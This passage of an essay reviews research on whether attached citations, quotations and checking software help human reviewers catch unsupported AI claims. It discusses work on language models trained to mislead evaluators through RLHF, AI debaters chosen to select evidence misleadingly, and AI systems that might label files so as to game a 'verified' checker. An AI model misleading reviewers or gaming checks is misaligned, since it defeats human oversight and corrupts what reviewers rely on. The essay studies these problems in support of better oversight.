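In both experiments, people chose whether to check. Those who did may have been more careful or better informed, and might have been more accurate even without checking. But if people mostly check difficult questions, their lower accuracy on those questions will make checking look less useful than it is.

The chatbot experiment illustrates this problem. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted them more than usual. If consulting them improved answers, we would expect a difference there too. More likely, people who use several tools differ from others in some way that also makes them more accurate. Yazan and colleagues still suggest consulting other AI tools to verify answers, but their results only weakly support this.

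The 13-point gap between people who clicked Theta's links and those who didn't has the same weakness. Every participant also answered four questions without links, so researchers could test whether the frequent clickers did better on those too. If they did, part of the gap came from differences between the people, not from the clicking.

### Can a citation verify a claim?

Fok and Weld argue that AI explanations improve decisions only by helping people verify the answer. They compared 29 published tests of explanations and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The other 24 showed no clear advantage of this kind. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, which could have influenced their judgement.

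The maze example also shows the limits of verification. If a highlighted path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way through. Similarly, a claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it.

Fok and Weld then change the question, asking which of three exits is closest. A path to one exit is no longer enough to verify the answer, because a person needs to see the shortest path to each of the three.

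Many claims in AI answers are hard to verify from a single passage. A passage can show that a particular trial found a benefit, but it usually can't show that most trials found one, that a treatment is the best available, or that there is no evidence of harm. A more precise link doesn't help with those claims, because the reviewer needs a trustworthy survey of the evidence or has to look at the alternatives.

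A citation works better for a single fact, such as Einstein's place of birth, but the reviewer still has to know enough to recognise that the cited passage settles it.

### A claim that matches its source and still misleads

Suppose the AI system again writes that road deaths in Harnsey fell by 40 percent after the council lowered the speed limit. This time, page 41 of the council's report reads: "In the year after the council lowered the speed limit, road deaths fell by 40 percent, from five to three." A reviewer who compares the two sentences will find the same event and number, and will probably approve the claim.

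But according to the report's next paragraph, the whole fall occurred on the bypass, where the speed limit hadn't changed. Although the AI's sentence is literally true, most readers will take it to mean that the lower limit saved lives, and the report gives evidence against that.

Even without that paragraph, the claim could mislead in several ways that page 41 wouldn't reveal:

- The system may have left out contrary evidence. The next year's report might show five deaths again.
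- The report itself may be wrong, and the council may have withdrawn it. Science has the same problem with retracted papers. To find them, a person has to look up each cited paper in a database of more than 60,000 entries, which authors don't routinely do, according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a description of a tool for checking manuscripts.
- The reviewer may not know how much small numbers vary. If Harnsey averages four road deaths a year and they occur independently, the chance of three or fewer in any year is e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2 + 4³/6), or about 43 percent. A fall from five to three is therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

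Authors make some of these errors too. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes software for checking citations, lists omitted qualifications and selective use of results among the common errors in scientific citation.

Subtle misrepresentation is hard to classify even with the right passage at hand. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts incorrect citations into nine types, including changed numbers, overgeneralisation and claims that the evidence supports only in part. Two annotators independently labelled the same examples, with agreement (kappa) of 0.63 on one set and 0.76 on another. They would probably have agreed more often on whether a citation was wrong than on the type of error. The eight AI models in the study did worst on errors that depend on meaning.

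That test also gave the annotators and models the relevant passage, so it couldn't measure how often a reviewer would miss a qualification on the next page or a contrary result in another paper.

### When the system under review selects the evidence

An AI system that attaches sources also determines which evidence the reviewer sees first. It can mislead a reviewer without inventing anything, for example by linking to page 41 of one report and not to the next year's report.

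In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested what people do with genuine quotations that someone else has selected. Human judges answered questions about short stories they couldn't read. An AI adviser argued for one of two answers, and software confirmed which of its quotations came from the story. The researchers assigned the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

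The judges chose the right answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without an adviser. The quotations and arguments helped, but the judges could still be misled. Even if they made no mistakes when the adviser was right, they must have been wrong in 44 percent of the cases where it argued for the wrong answer.

When a second AI adviser argued for the other answer, the judges' accuracy rose to 88 percent. The second adviser had a reason to present evidence the first had left out. In tests with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered accuracy, while making both opposing advisers more persuasive raised it.

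An earlier study with human advisers, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found a similar weakness. When judges had a single adviser, 52 percent of their mistakes involved failing to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

Khan and colleagues instructed their advisers to defend wrong answers, which companies don't normally do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training could have a similar effect. They trained small models, now long out of date, using rewards based on human judgements. Evaluators then saw a story, a question, and a model's answer with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

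After the models were trained, evaluators approved their answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 percent with one type of reward and from 47 to 70 percent with another. Some of the models' arguments contained invented evidence. Others used real fragments of the story to support a wrong answer, and evaluators found these hard to reject even when they compared them with the text.

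There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards wasn't given the stories at all. Under these conditions, the models could hardly learn to answer correctly and could learn little except how to sound convincing.

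When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The original team replied that they had intentionally limited the information as part of a realistic design, but their paper didn't mention this.

The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and their objections don't undermine what those tests show about checking. Before any of the disputed training, people who had the full story still approved more than 40 percent of the wrong answers. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which is far too much to read carefully in three minutes. A reviewer who opens a long report shortly before a deadline is in much the same position.

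A system can also leave out contrary evidence even if its training didn't reward persuasion. Research agents that rarely open the documents they cite, like those Singha Roy and colleagues audited, can easily miss qualifications that aren't in the search extracts.

Showing a checker both sides may not be enough either, at least when the checker is an AI model. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested AI judges that listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Some judges gave one-sided verdicts on claims where the evidence conflicted. In most of those cases, their lists included evidence against the verdict, although the rates were lower for two open models (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37).

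## Why do reviewers skip checks, and what makes them check more?

Checking takes time and can still miss an error, so reviewers have to decide which claims are worth the effort. A simple model of that decision shows how an attached source could make a check both easier and less likely.

### When a check is worth the effort

The model extends the earlier rule for when a check is worth making. A reviewer checks a claim when

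q × d × L > c

- **q** is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the source doesn't support the claim.
- **d** is the chance that a check would reveal the problem.
- **L** is the loss the reviewer avoids by catching it, measured here in minutes.
- **c** is the cost of the check, also in minutes.

In a hypothetical example, a claim names a report but has no link, and finding the right page would take three minutes. The reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the report doesn't support the claim. If it doesn't, a check would reveal this 80 percent of the time, and catching the error would save 50 minutes. On average, the check would save 0.10 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 minutes and take three, so the reviewer makes it.

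Now an AI system adds a link to the page, which cuts the time needed to check the claim from three minutes to two. The link also makes the claim seem more reliable, so q falls to 0.04. The check is now worth only 0.04 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.6 minutes, so the reviewer skips it even though it takes less time than before.

If d and L stay the same, a link makes a check more attractive only when it lowers c by a larger proportion than it lowers q. If a check took two minutes, the reviewer in this example would keep checking as long as q stayed above 0.05.

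Skipping the check may be the right decision. It saves the reviewer time if adding links really did reduce the share of unsupported claims to 4 percent. But if the share is still 10 percent, the reviewer has skipped a two-minute check that would save four minutes on average.

L is also the reviewer's own loss, which may be much smaller than everyone else's. A peer reviewer who misses a wrong drug dose will probably never hear about it, even if it kills a patient. So it can be sensible for a reviewer to skip a check that readers would badly want them to make.

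We can't tell which term is responsible by watching someone skip a check. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that people who verify very little may be managing their time rather than trusting the AI. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), even people who have little trust in a system may accept its output without checking it when a task demands more attention than they have. Warning these people that AI makes mistakes would raise q, but it wouldn't give them more time.

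Some people do say they take the stakes into account. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11 percent of the ChatGPT users among them described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted an answer "100%" when it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because an answer doesn't become less likely to be true when it matters more. In the model's terms, q is the same in both cases, but L is higher when the answer has to be correct.

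### Testing the costs and benefits with mazes

The model is a version of the framework that Helena Vasconcelos and her co-authors tested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI, and most had to decide which of four exits was correct. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time.

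When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted more of its wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most effort, but made no clear difference in small or medium-sized ones.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Some people saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, while others saw the same path written beside it as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). In medium and large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the drawing. The written directions were no better than no explanation. In another version, the path changed colour wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

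To test the effect of stakes, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. Drawing the path seems to have had a bigger effect than the larger bonus.

These experiments support the parts of the model about cost and stakes, but they provide little evidence about q because the researchers tried to hold trust constant, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was. The written directions didn't increase overreliance, which they should have done if an explanation raised trust just by being there. This counts against the idea that sources mainly reassure people. The result may not apply to citations, though, because directions look less scholarly and a path through a wall is a much more obvious error than a misquotation.

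### When several reviewers could check the same claim

A reviewer gains less from checking a claim if they expect someone else to check it too. With the original numbers (q = 0.10 and c = 3), a lone reviewer gains four minutes from a check that takes three. If a colleague is certain to check the same claim, the reviewer's own check helps only with the 20 percent of errors the colleague would miss, so its value falls to 0.8 minutes.

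Usually nobody knows what the others will do. Suppose that n reviewers each check with probability p, and that each of them would suffer the full loss if the error got through. If checking were worth more than it costs, more of them would do it, and if it were worth less, fewer would. They settle at the point where

q × d × L × (1 − d × p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c

| Reviewers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that someone catches the error |
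|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 31% | 44% |
| 4 | 11% | 32% |

In this model, adding reviewers makes it less likely that anyone catches the error. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and psychologists call the wider pattern diffusion of responsibility.

Real reviewers don't decide by solving equations, and some check out of habit or pride, so the true effect is probably weaker. The evidence from peer review is also indirect. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) describes invented citations that survived review at leading conferences, where several people normally read each paper. We would expect this if each reviewer left the references to the others, but also if each thought they weren't worth checking.

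An editor could remove the uncertainty about who will check each citation by dividing the citations among the reviewers. With four reviewers and 100 citations, each reviewer would get 25 and know that nobody else would check them, so each check would again be worth four minutes of the reviewer's time.

### Making the check cheaper

The most direct way to lower c is to show the supporting passage next to the claim, so the reviewer only has to compare the two. The maze experiments suggest that this could help, since the same information worked when it was shown on the maze but not when it was shown beside the maze.

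However, a short quotation may also lower d, because the reviewer can't see a qualification in the source's next paragraph. Suppose reading a quotation takes half a minute and reveals 40 percent of unsupported claims, compared with 80 percent for opening the source. The trusting reviewer with q = 0.04 would now check, because the expected benefit of 0.04 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.8 minutes is more than the half minute the check takes. That reviewer would then catch 40 percent of unsupported claims instead of none.

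For a more sceptical reviewer with q = 0.10, opening the source takes three minutes and brings a net gain of one minute, while reading only the quotation brings a net gain of 1.5 minutes. This reviewer has good reason to switch to the quotation, and will then catch half as many errors as before. Showing the whole paragraph around the quotation should reduce the number of missed errors, though it would take slightly longer to read.

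### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to require reviewers to put in some of the effort. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people before they accept an answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. Once people have done that, evaluating the AI's answer takes less effort.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to get it. Others saw it immediately.

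| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without. By a rough calculation, forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain.

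That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for a reviewer, because doubting a sound claim usually takes a few minutes, while approving an unsupported one can do lasting damage.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Individuals who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On average, however, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but did not rate them as significantly less trustworthy or less pleasant to use.

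The researchers also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent). Only those who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved at identifying both the ingredient and its best replacement.

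A later test, closer to document review, was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

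People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes to the plan. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but in the main comparison no exercise was significantly better than going without one. Participants found considering changes to the plan more helpful, although it was less effective.

An additional analysis that adjusts for differences between people is supposed to agree with the main results, but it associates the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback than no exercise. It also shows people doing better on the drafts with errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted accurate answers as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, people did give more accurate feedback with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise, but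 the published version doesn't establish this.

The wording of a prompt may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged information better when the system phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. In the example where page 41 of Harnsey's road safety report gives a 40 percent fall in serious injuries, an interface could ask "What fell by 40 percent, according to page 41?" and leave a blank that reviewers could fill in correctly only by reading more than the number.

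Answering such a question for every citation in a long report would be exhausting, and most experiments on cognitive forcing involve only a short series of separate decisions. It would make more sense to require an answer for the most important claims and a random sample of the rest.

### Raising the stakes for reviewers

An institution can also give reviewers more to lose. Suppose a journal audits a share *a* of the claims that a reviewer approves, and the reviewer faces a penalty F for each unsupported claim the audit finds. F could be extra work or a loss of standing, again expressed in minutes. The condition for checking becomes

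q × d × (L + a × F) > c

The reviewer skipped the check because q was 0.04 and c was two minutes. If the journal audits 5 percent of claims, F, the trouble a reviewer faces for one missed error, has to exceed 250 minutes to change that decision. More than four hours is a lot to impose on a volunteer, who can stop reviewing.

It is much cheaper to audit whether the reviewer made the check. Reviewers could sign a record of the claims they had checked, and an auditor could ask them about a few at random. A reviewer who had signed without looking would face the penalty whether or not the claim was wrong, so the condition would be

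q × d × L + a × F > c

Now the penalty F only has to exceed eight minutes. It can be much smaller because it applies to every skipped check the audit finds, not only to the few where the source failed to support the claim.

If the auditor asked only for the supporting passage, though, reviewers could copy the one the AI had already provided. They would find it harder to fake an answer about what comes just after that passage in the source.

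### Penalties for authors

The best-known new penalty is a one-year ban for authors, which the preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026. It applies when a submission shows beyond doubt that its authors didn't check what an AI had written. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in a statement reported by 404 Media that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". Examples of this evidence included invented references and a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text.

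TechSpot reports that moderators have to flag and verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and that authors can appeal. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. But even a small chance of losing access for a year should worry an author who depends on arXiv, so the rule may work without catching most offenders.

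arXiv's policy is much less likely to reduce misquotation than made-up references. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). A reference to a nonexistent paper can meet that standard, but a misquotation of a real one rarely will, because people also misread papers they have opened.

Authors can therefore protect themselves by confirming that every reference exists, which software can do. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Tay says the remaining problems are minor errors in the details and real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. If the ban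 pushes authors towards such tools, reviewers will see fewer errors they can catch with a quick search, and the rest will take longer to find.

### Software that looks for a number

Software can also try to check the claims themselves. The simplest way to check a number is to search for it in the source, but *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails.

The researchers studied papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents researched 15 open scientific problems and wrote up the results. The agents' files were public, so the researchers could try to trace each number to the experiment that produced it. One researcher labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers, and another independently labelled 48 of them with very similar results.

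Of the 211 numbers that were results, the agent's files supported 158 and didn't support 53. Only six of the 53 had no source in the files. The other 47 appeared there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a measure of the extra operations in a quantum computation, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step took.

The sample included extra numbers that the team's own software had approved, so these counts need adjusting. After adjustment, 81 percent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. By a rough calculation from these figures, about a fifth to a quarter of all numerical results in these papers were misattributed.

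A test that only looks for the number in the agent's files accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported claims. The researchers also slightly altered correct and incorrect numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, and about 88 percent of those still matched a number in the files. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so almost any value will turn up somewhere. Someone who scans page 41 for "40 percent" and stops before the word "injuries" makes the same mistake.

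### A stricter score

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also looks at the words around each number. It works in three steps.

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that matches the number after rounding. It ignores text the agent wrote for people to read, since an agent repeating a number in its notes isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each matching entry, and calculates a score.
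3. It repeats the process with ten slightly different numbers as decoys. It certifies the original only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

The score is

shared words / (√(distinct words in either text) × √(words around the claim))

If nine words surround the claim, the label has seven, and three appear in both, there are 13 distinct words. The score is 3 / (√13 × √9), or about 0.28. Dividing by the number of distinct words keeps long, general labels from matching everything.

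The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92 percent) were traceable. It certified only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. But it misses most of the traceable ones. On papers the researchers hadn't used to develop it, it found about a third of the traceable numbers and certified 23 percent of all the numbers. More than half of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable, so "not verified" doesn't mean a number is false.

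Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The two methods worked best together. On claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

The checker's results also cast doubt on an AI judge that had audited the same papers. The judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as papers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14 percent of the numbers in Opus's papers, compared with 63 percent in Sol's. The judge had run only two or three tests of numbers on each paper, mostly on headline results. Opus may have got those right while being careless with the rest, although the researchers would need more human labels to confirm this. Peer reviewers who look up only a few central citations could be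 misled in the same way.

All of this evidence comes from one benchmark, and the checker compares papers with an agent's own result files, not with published sources. The labels are also uncertain, since only 15 of 20 numbers got the same label when the main annotator relabelled them without seeing the original labels. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so misattribution may be slightly more common than reported.

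### Flagging claims for review

Software can also alert reviewers to doubtful claims. In *ProvenanceTrace*, Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) describe a system that splits an AI's output into separate claims, searches for evidence, and either links each claim to a source or flags it. They tested it on a group of AI agents giving investment advice and on general questions answered from Wikipedia.

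The system flagged 12.6 percent of 23,093 financial claims and 30.4 percent of 3,082 general ones. Financial answers averaged about three or four flags each, few enough for a person to check them all.

Saxena and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, which is misleading. In the Wikipedia test, the search's top five results included no supporting source 27 percent of the time, so many of the flagged claims may have been correct. Another language model judged whether claims were supported, and the researchers haven't yet compared its judgments with those of people.

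The lower rate for finance may also be an underestimate. The evidence included the agents' own logs, which can contain text that an agent generated earlier. If one agent makes an unsupported statement and another repeats it, the system could treat the log of the first statement as support for the second.

### Does a "verified" mark move the problem up a level?

A reviewer may trust a "verified" mark from software without checking the claim, just as they might have trusted a citation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error people make with automated aids, which are following wrong advice and missing problems the aid didn't flag. A reviewer could likewise accept a wrong mark or assume that a claim with no warning is fine. The study applies this idea to AI auditors by testing whether they rely too much on assurances from other software.

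Expertise may not be enough to keep reviewers from trusting AI too much. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even specialists overtrusted wrong AI answers when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

About 8 percent of the numbers certified by Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker were unsupported. In the model, with the same illustrative values for d and L, checking one certified number is worth 0.08 × 0.8 × 50 = 3.2 minutes, so a two-minute check is still worthwhile. A reviewer who takes "verified" to mean that only 1 percent are wrong would value the check at 0.4 minutes and skip it.

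The mark can still help reviewers a great deal in deciding which numbers to check. Of 100 numbers from papers like these, the checker would certify about 23, and only one or two of those would be unsupported. Between 20 and 35 of the other 77 would be unsupported. A reviewer with time for ten checks should use nearly all of them on numbers without a mark.

A checking tool also has an advantage over a citation because researchers can test the tool on a few hundred claims and publish its error rate, while nobody can test in advance whether the next citation will be sound. Reviewers still have to decide whether to trust the tool, but one careful test can help thousands of them decide.

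That only works if the test stays valid. A checker that compares words can reward an AI system for labelling its files to match its prose, even if the numbers in those files don't belong under those labels. If developers train their systems to get the mark, it could become a less reliable sign that a source supports the claim, but it would look the same to reviewers. Someone would have to keep checking new samples of marked claims against their sources by hand.

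## How can real checking be measured?

Researchers can test reviewers much as they test checking software, by giving them claims already known to be supported or unsupported and counting the ones they flag. Most studies have used easier measures, and on each of the usual ones a reviewer can score well without checking or badly despite checking.

| Measure | Good score without checking | Bad score despite checking |
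|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A person who gives the responsible answer | A person who forgets routine checks |
| Hovers and clicks | A person who opens a page and closes it at once | A person who reads the passage in a preview |
| Time on the source | A person who leaves the page open and makes coffee | An expert who finds the passage in seconds |
| Eye-tracking | A person who looks at the passage without comparing it with the claim | A person who reads a printed copy |
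| Trust scales, if low trust counts as vigilance | A person who distrusts all AI systems | A person who checked ten claims and found them sound |
| Amount of editing | A person who rewrites sentences for style | A person who corrects the one wrong word |
| Written justifications | A person who copies the AI's own evidence | A person who checks carefully and writes "fine" |
| Catch rate | A person who flags every claim | A person who notices an error and doesn't report it |

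### What the indirect measures miss

Self-reports are better for learning why people check than for measuring how often they do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About 75 percent of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Their checks included comparing the answer with other websites, so the figure doesn't show how many people used the attached sources.

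Counting clicks doesn't rely on people's memory, but the count depends on the design. Previews can reduce clicks, so comparing click rates could make a more helpful design look worse. Clicks are also weak evidence of what people took in. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a link when the AI was wrong still usually gave the wrong answer.

The time reviewers spend isn't a reliable measure of checking either. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) trained some reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and then sent everyone a manuscript with nine major planted errors. Trained reviewers found about three of the errors and untrained reviewers about two, but the groups reported spending similar amounts of time.

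Eye-tracking can distinguish people who never looked at the evidence from people who looked and didn't recognise what they saw. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 32 students search screens full of similar shapes for an occasional T or O. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32 percent of the targets. They never looked at 17.8 percent of the targets, so they must have looked at the other 14 percent or so and still reported that nothing was there. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is much harder than spotting a letter, so a reviewer who reads the right passage may still miss the error.

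Checking a claim can reasonably raise or lower trust, so a trust scale can't show whether anyone checked. PaperTrail's reliance score is based on the amount of editing, which doesn't separate corrections from changes of style. Workplace studies use a similar measure. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members independently reviewed 507 findings an agent had collected about the work of ten scholars. The main measure was the share of findings that both of them accepted or edited. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the agent's drafts are useful, but a reviewer who accepted everything unread would have raised the score.

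Written justifications are more informative because they can show whether a reviewer flagged a claim for the right reason. A reviewer might flag the claim about road deaths in Harnsey because 40 percent sounds high, without noticing that page 41 is about serious injuries. But writing a reason for every decision makes people think harder than they normally would, and they can have an AI assistant write the reasons. Justifications therefore work best as a supplement to a test with known errors.

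### Errors planted in manuscripts

Journals have run such tests for decades. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, the 221 people who responded found an average of two weaknesses, and 16 percent found none. In another trial that the review describes, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors.

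The largest was the *BMJ* trial that also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported the errors in more detail in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Each of the 607 reviewers received up to three manuscripts, and each manuscript had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first manuscript, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Across all these trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the major errors.

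Most of the errors were flaws in how the research was done, so these rates aren't estimates of how many misquotations reviewers would catch. The error closest to a misquotation, in the trial with 203 reviewers, was that the reviewed paper's results did not support its conclusions. 68 percent of the reviewers didn't notice, even though the results and conclusions were in the same document, with no link to open.

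Catch rates can also understate what reviewers see. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in the eight-error trial without knowing it. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three and offering to look for more, but nobody asked for them. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor deciding whether to publish, but the researchers would have recorded at most three errors out of eight.

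Schroter and colleagues acknowledged the same problem, but their later analysis suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. The easiest error to find was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others.

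The *BMJ* trial was also somewhat artificial. The reviewers knew the manuscripts were part of a study and were unpaid, so they may have made more or less effort than usual. Some discovered that the manuscripts came from published papers. A few of these reviewers assumed the work was good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and searched for more errors.

The participants were probably better reviewers than average. Only 48 percent of those invited agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after one review had found fewer major errors than those who continued (2.11 compared with 2.67). Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the next manuscript, but the benefit was no longer clear six months later.

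In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers took a paper written by an AI system, planted errors that misrepresented the system's results, and gave eight people up to an hour each to find them. Four of them had the paper and the code behind it, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four could also question an AI agent that had access to the full research record, and found an average of 3.50. The groups were tiny, but the large difference suggests that giving reviewers all the evidence does little good if they can't find the relevant part in time.

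### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer who flags every claim catches every unsupported one, so a test must also include claims that somebody has confirmed are supported. Flagging an unsupported claim is a hit, and flagging a supported one is a false alarm.

Many tests with planted errors count only the errors caught. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 errors and made 512 comments. With reasoning switched off, the same model caught 66 and made 704 comments. Across all the systems, though, those that caught more errors generally made more comments. Litvak warns that nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right, so we don't know how much of the higher catch rate came from flagging more.

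We can't count all of those comments as false alarms, because the original papers had flaws of their own. The same problem arose in *DiscoveryAgent*'s test of human reviewers. The group with the AI agent submitted 33 findings, of which 19 matched none of the planted errors, but some of those 19 may have been real errors in the paper.

Two other studies of AI checkers measured both errors caught and false alarms. *ScientistCrew* (2026) compares the share of planted errors that an AI auditor flagged with the share of untouched sentences it flagged. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers planted 90 errors in 15 papers to measure how many a checker caught. Separately, they had people examine its flags on 60 published papers to see how many were correct.

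Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons for a high catch rate. One is sensitivity, or how well a reviewer can tell unsupported claims from supported ones. The other is readiness to flag, which depends on how much evidence a reviewer wants before objecting. The usual formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

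Here d′ measures sensitivity, and the criterion c is lower for people who flag more readily. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 10 percent becomes −1.28.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
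| False alarms | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | 0.64 |

Reviewer A catches more errors than B, but only by flagging far more claims. If B flagged claims as readily as A while B's own sensitivity stayed the same, B would catch about 83 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 36 percent of the supported ones. Both rates are better than A's. With 100 claims each, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

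*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two AI aids can produce equal performance while leaving people with different thresholds for accepting evidence. Comparing performance alone can therefore miss differences between designs as well as between people. An accuracy score is even less useful when errors are rare. If 5 of 40 claims are unsupported, a reviewer who approves all 40 without reading them is right 87.5 percent of the time.

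The right threshold depends on how common errors are and what mistakes cost. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, give a standard formula for it. Simplified, it is

β = (share supported / share unsupported) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

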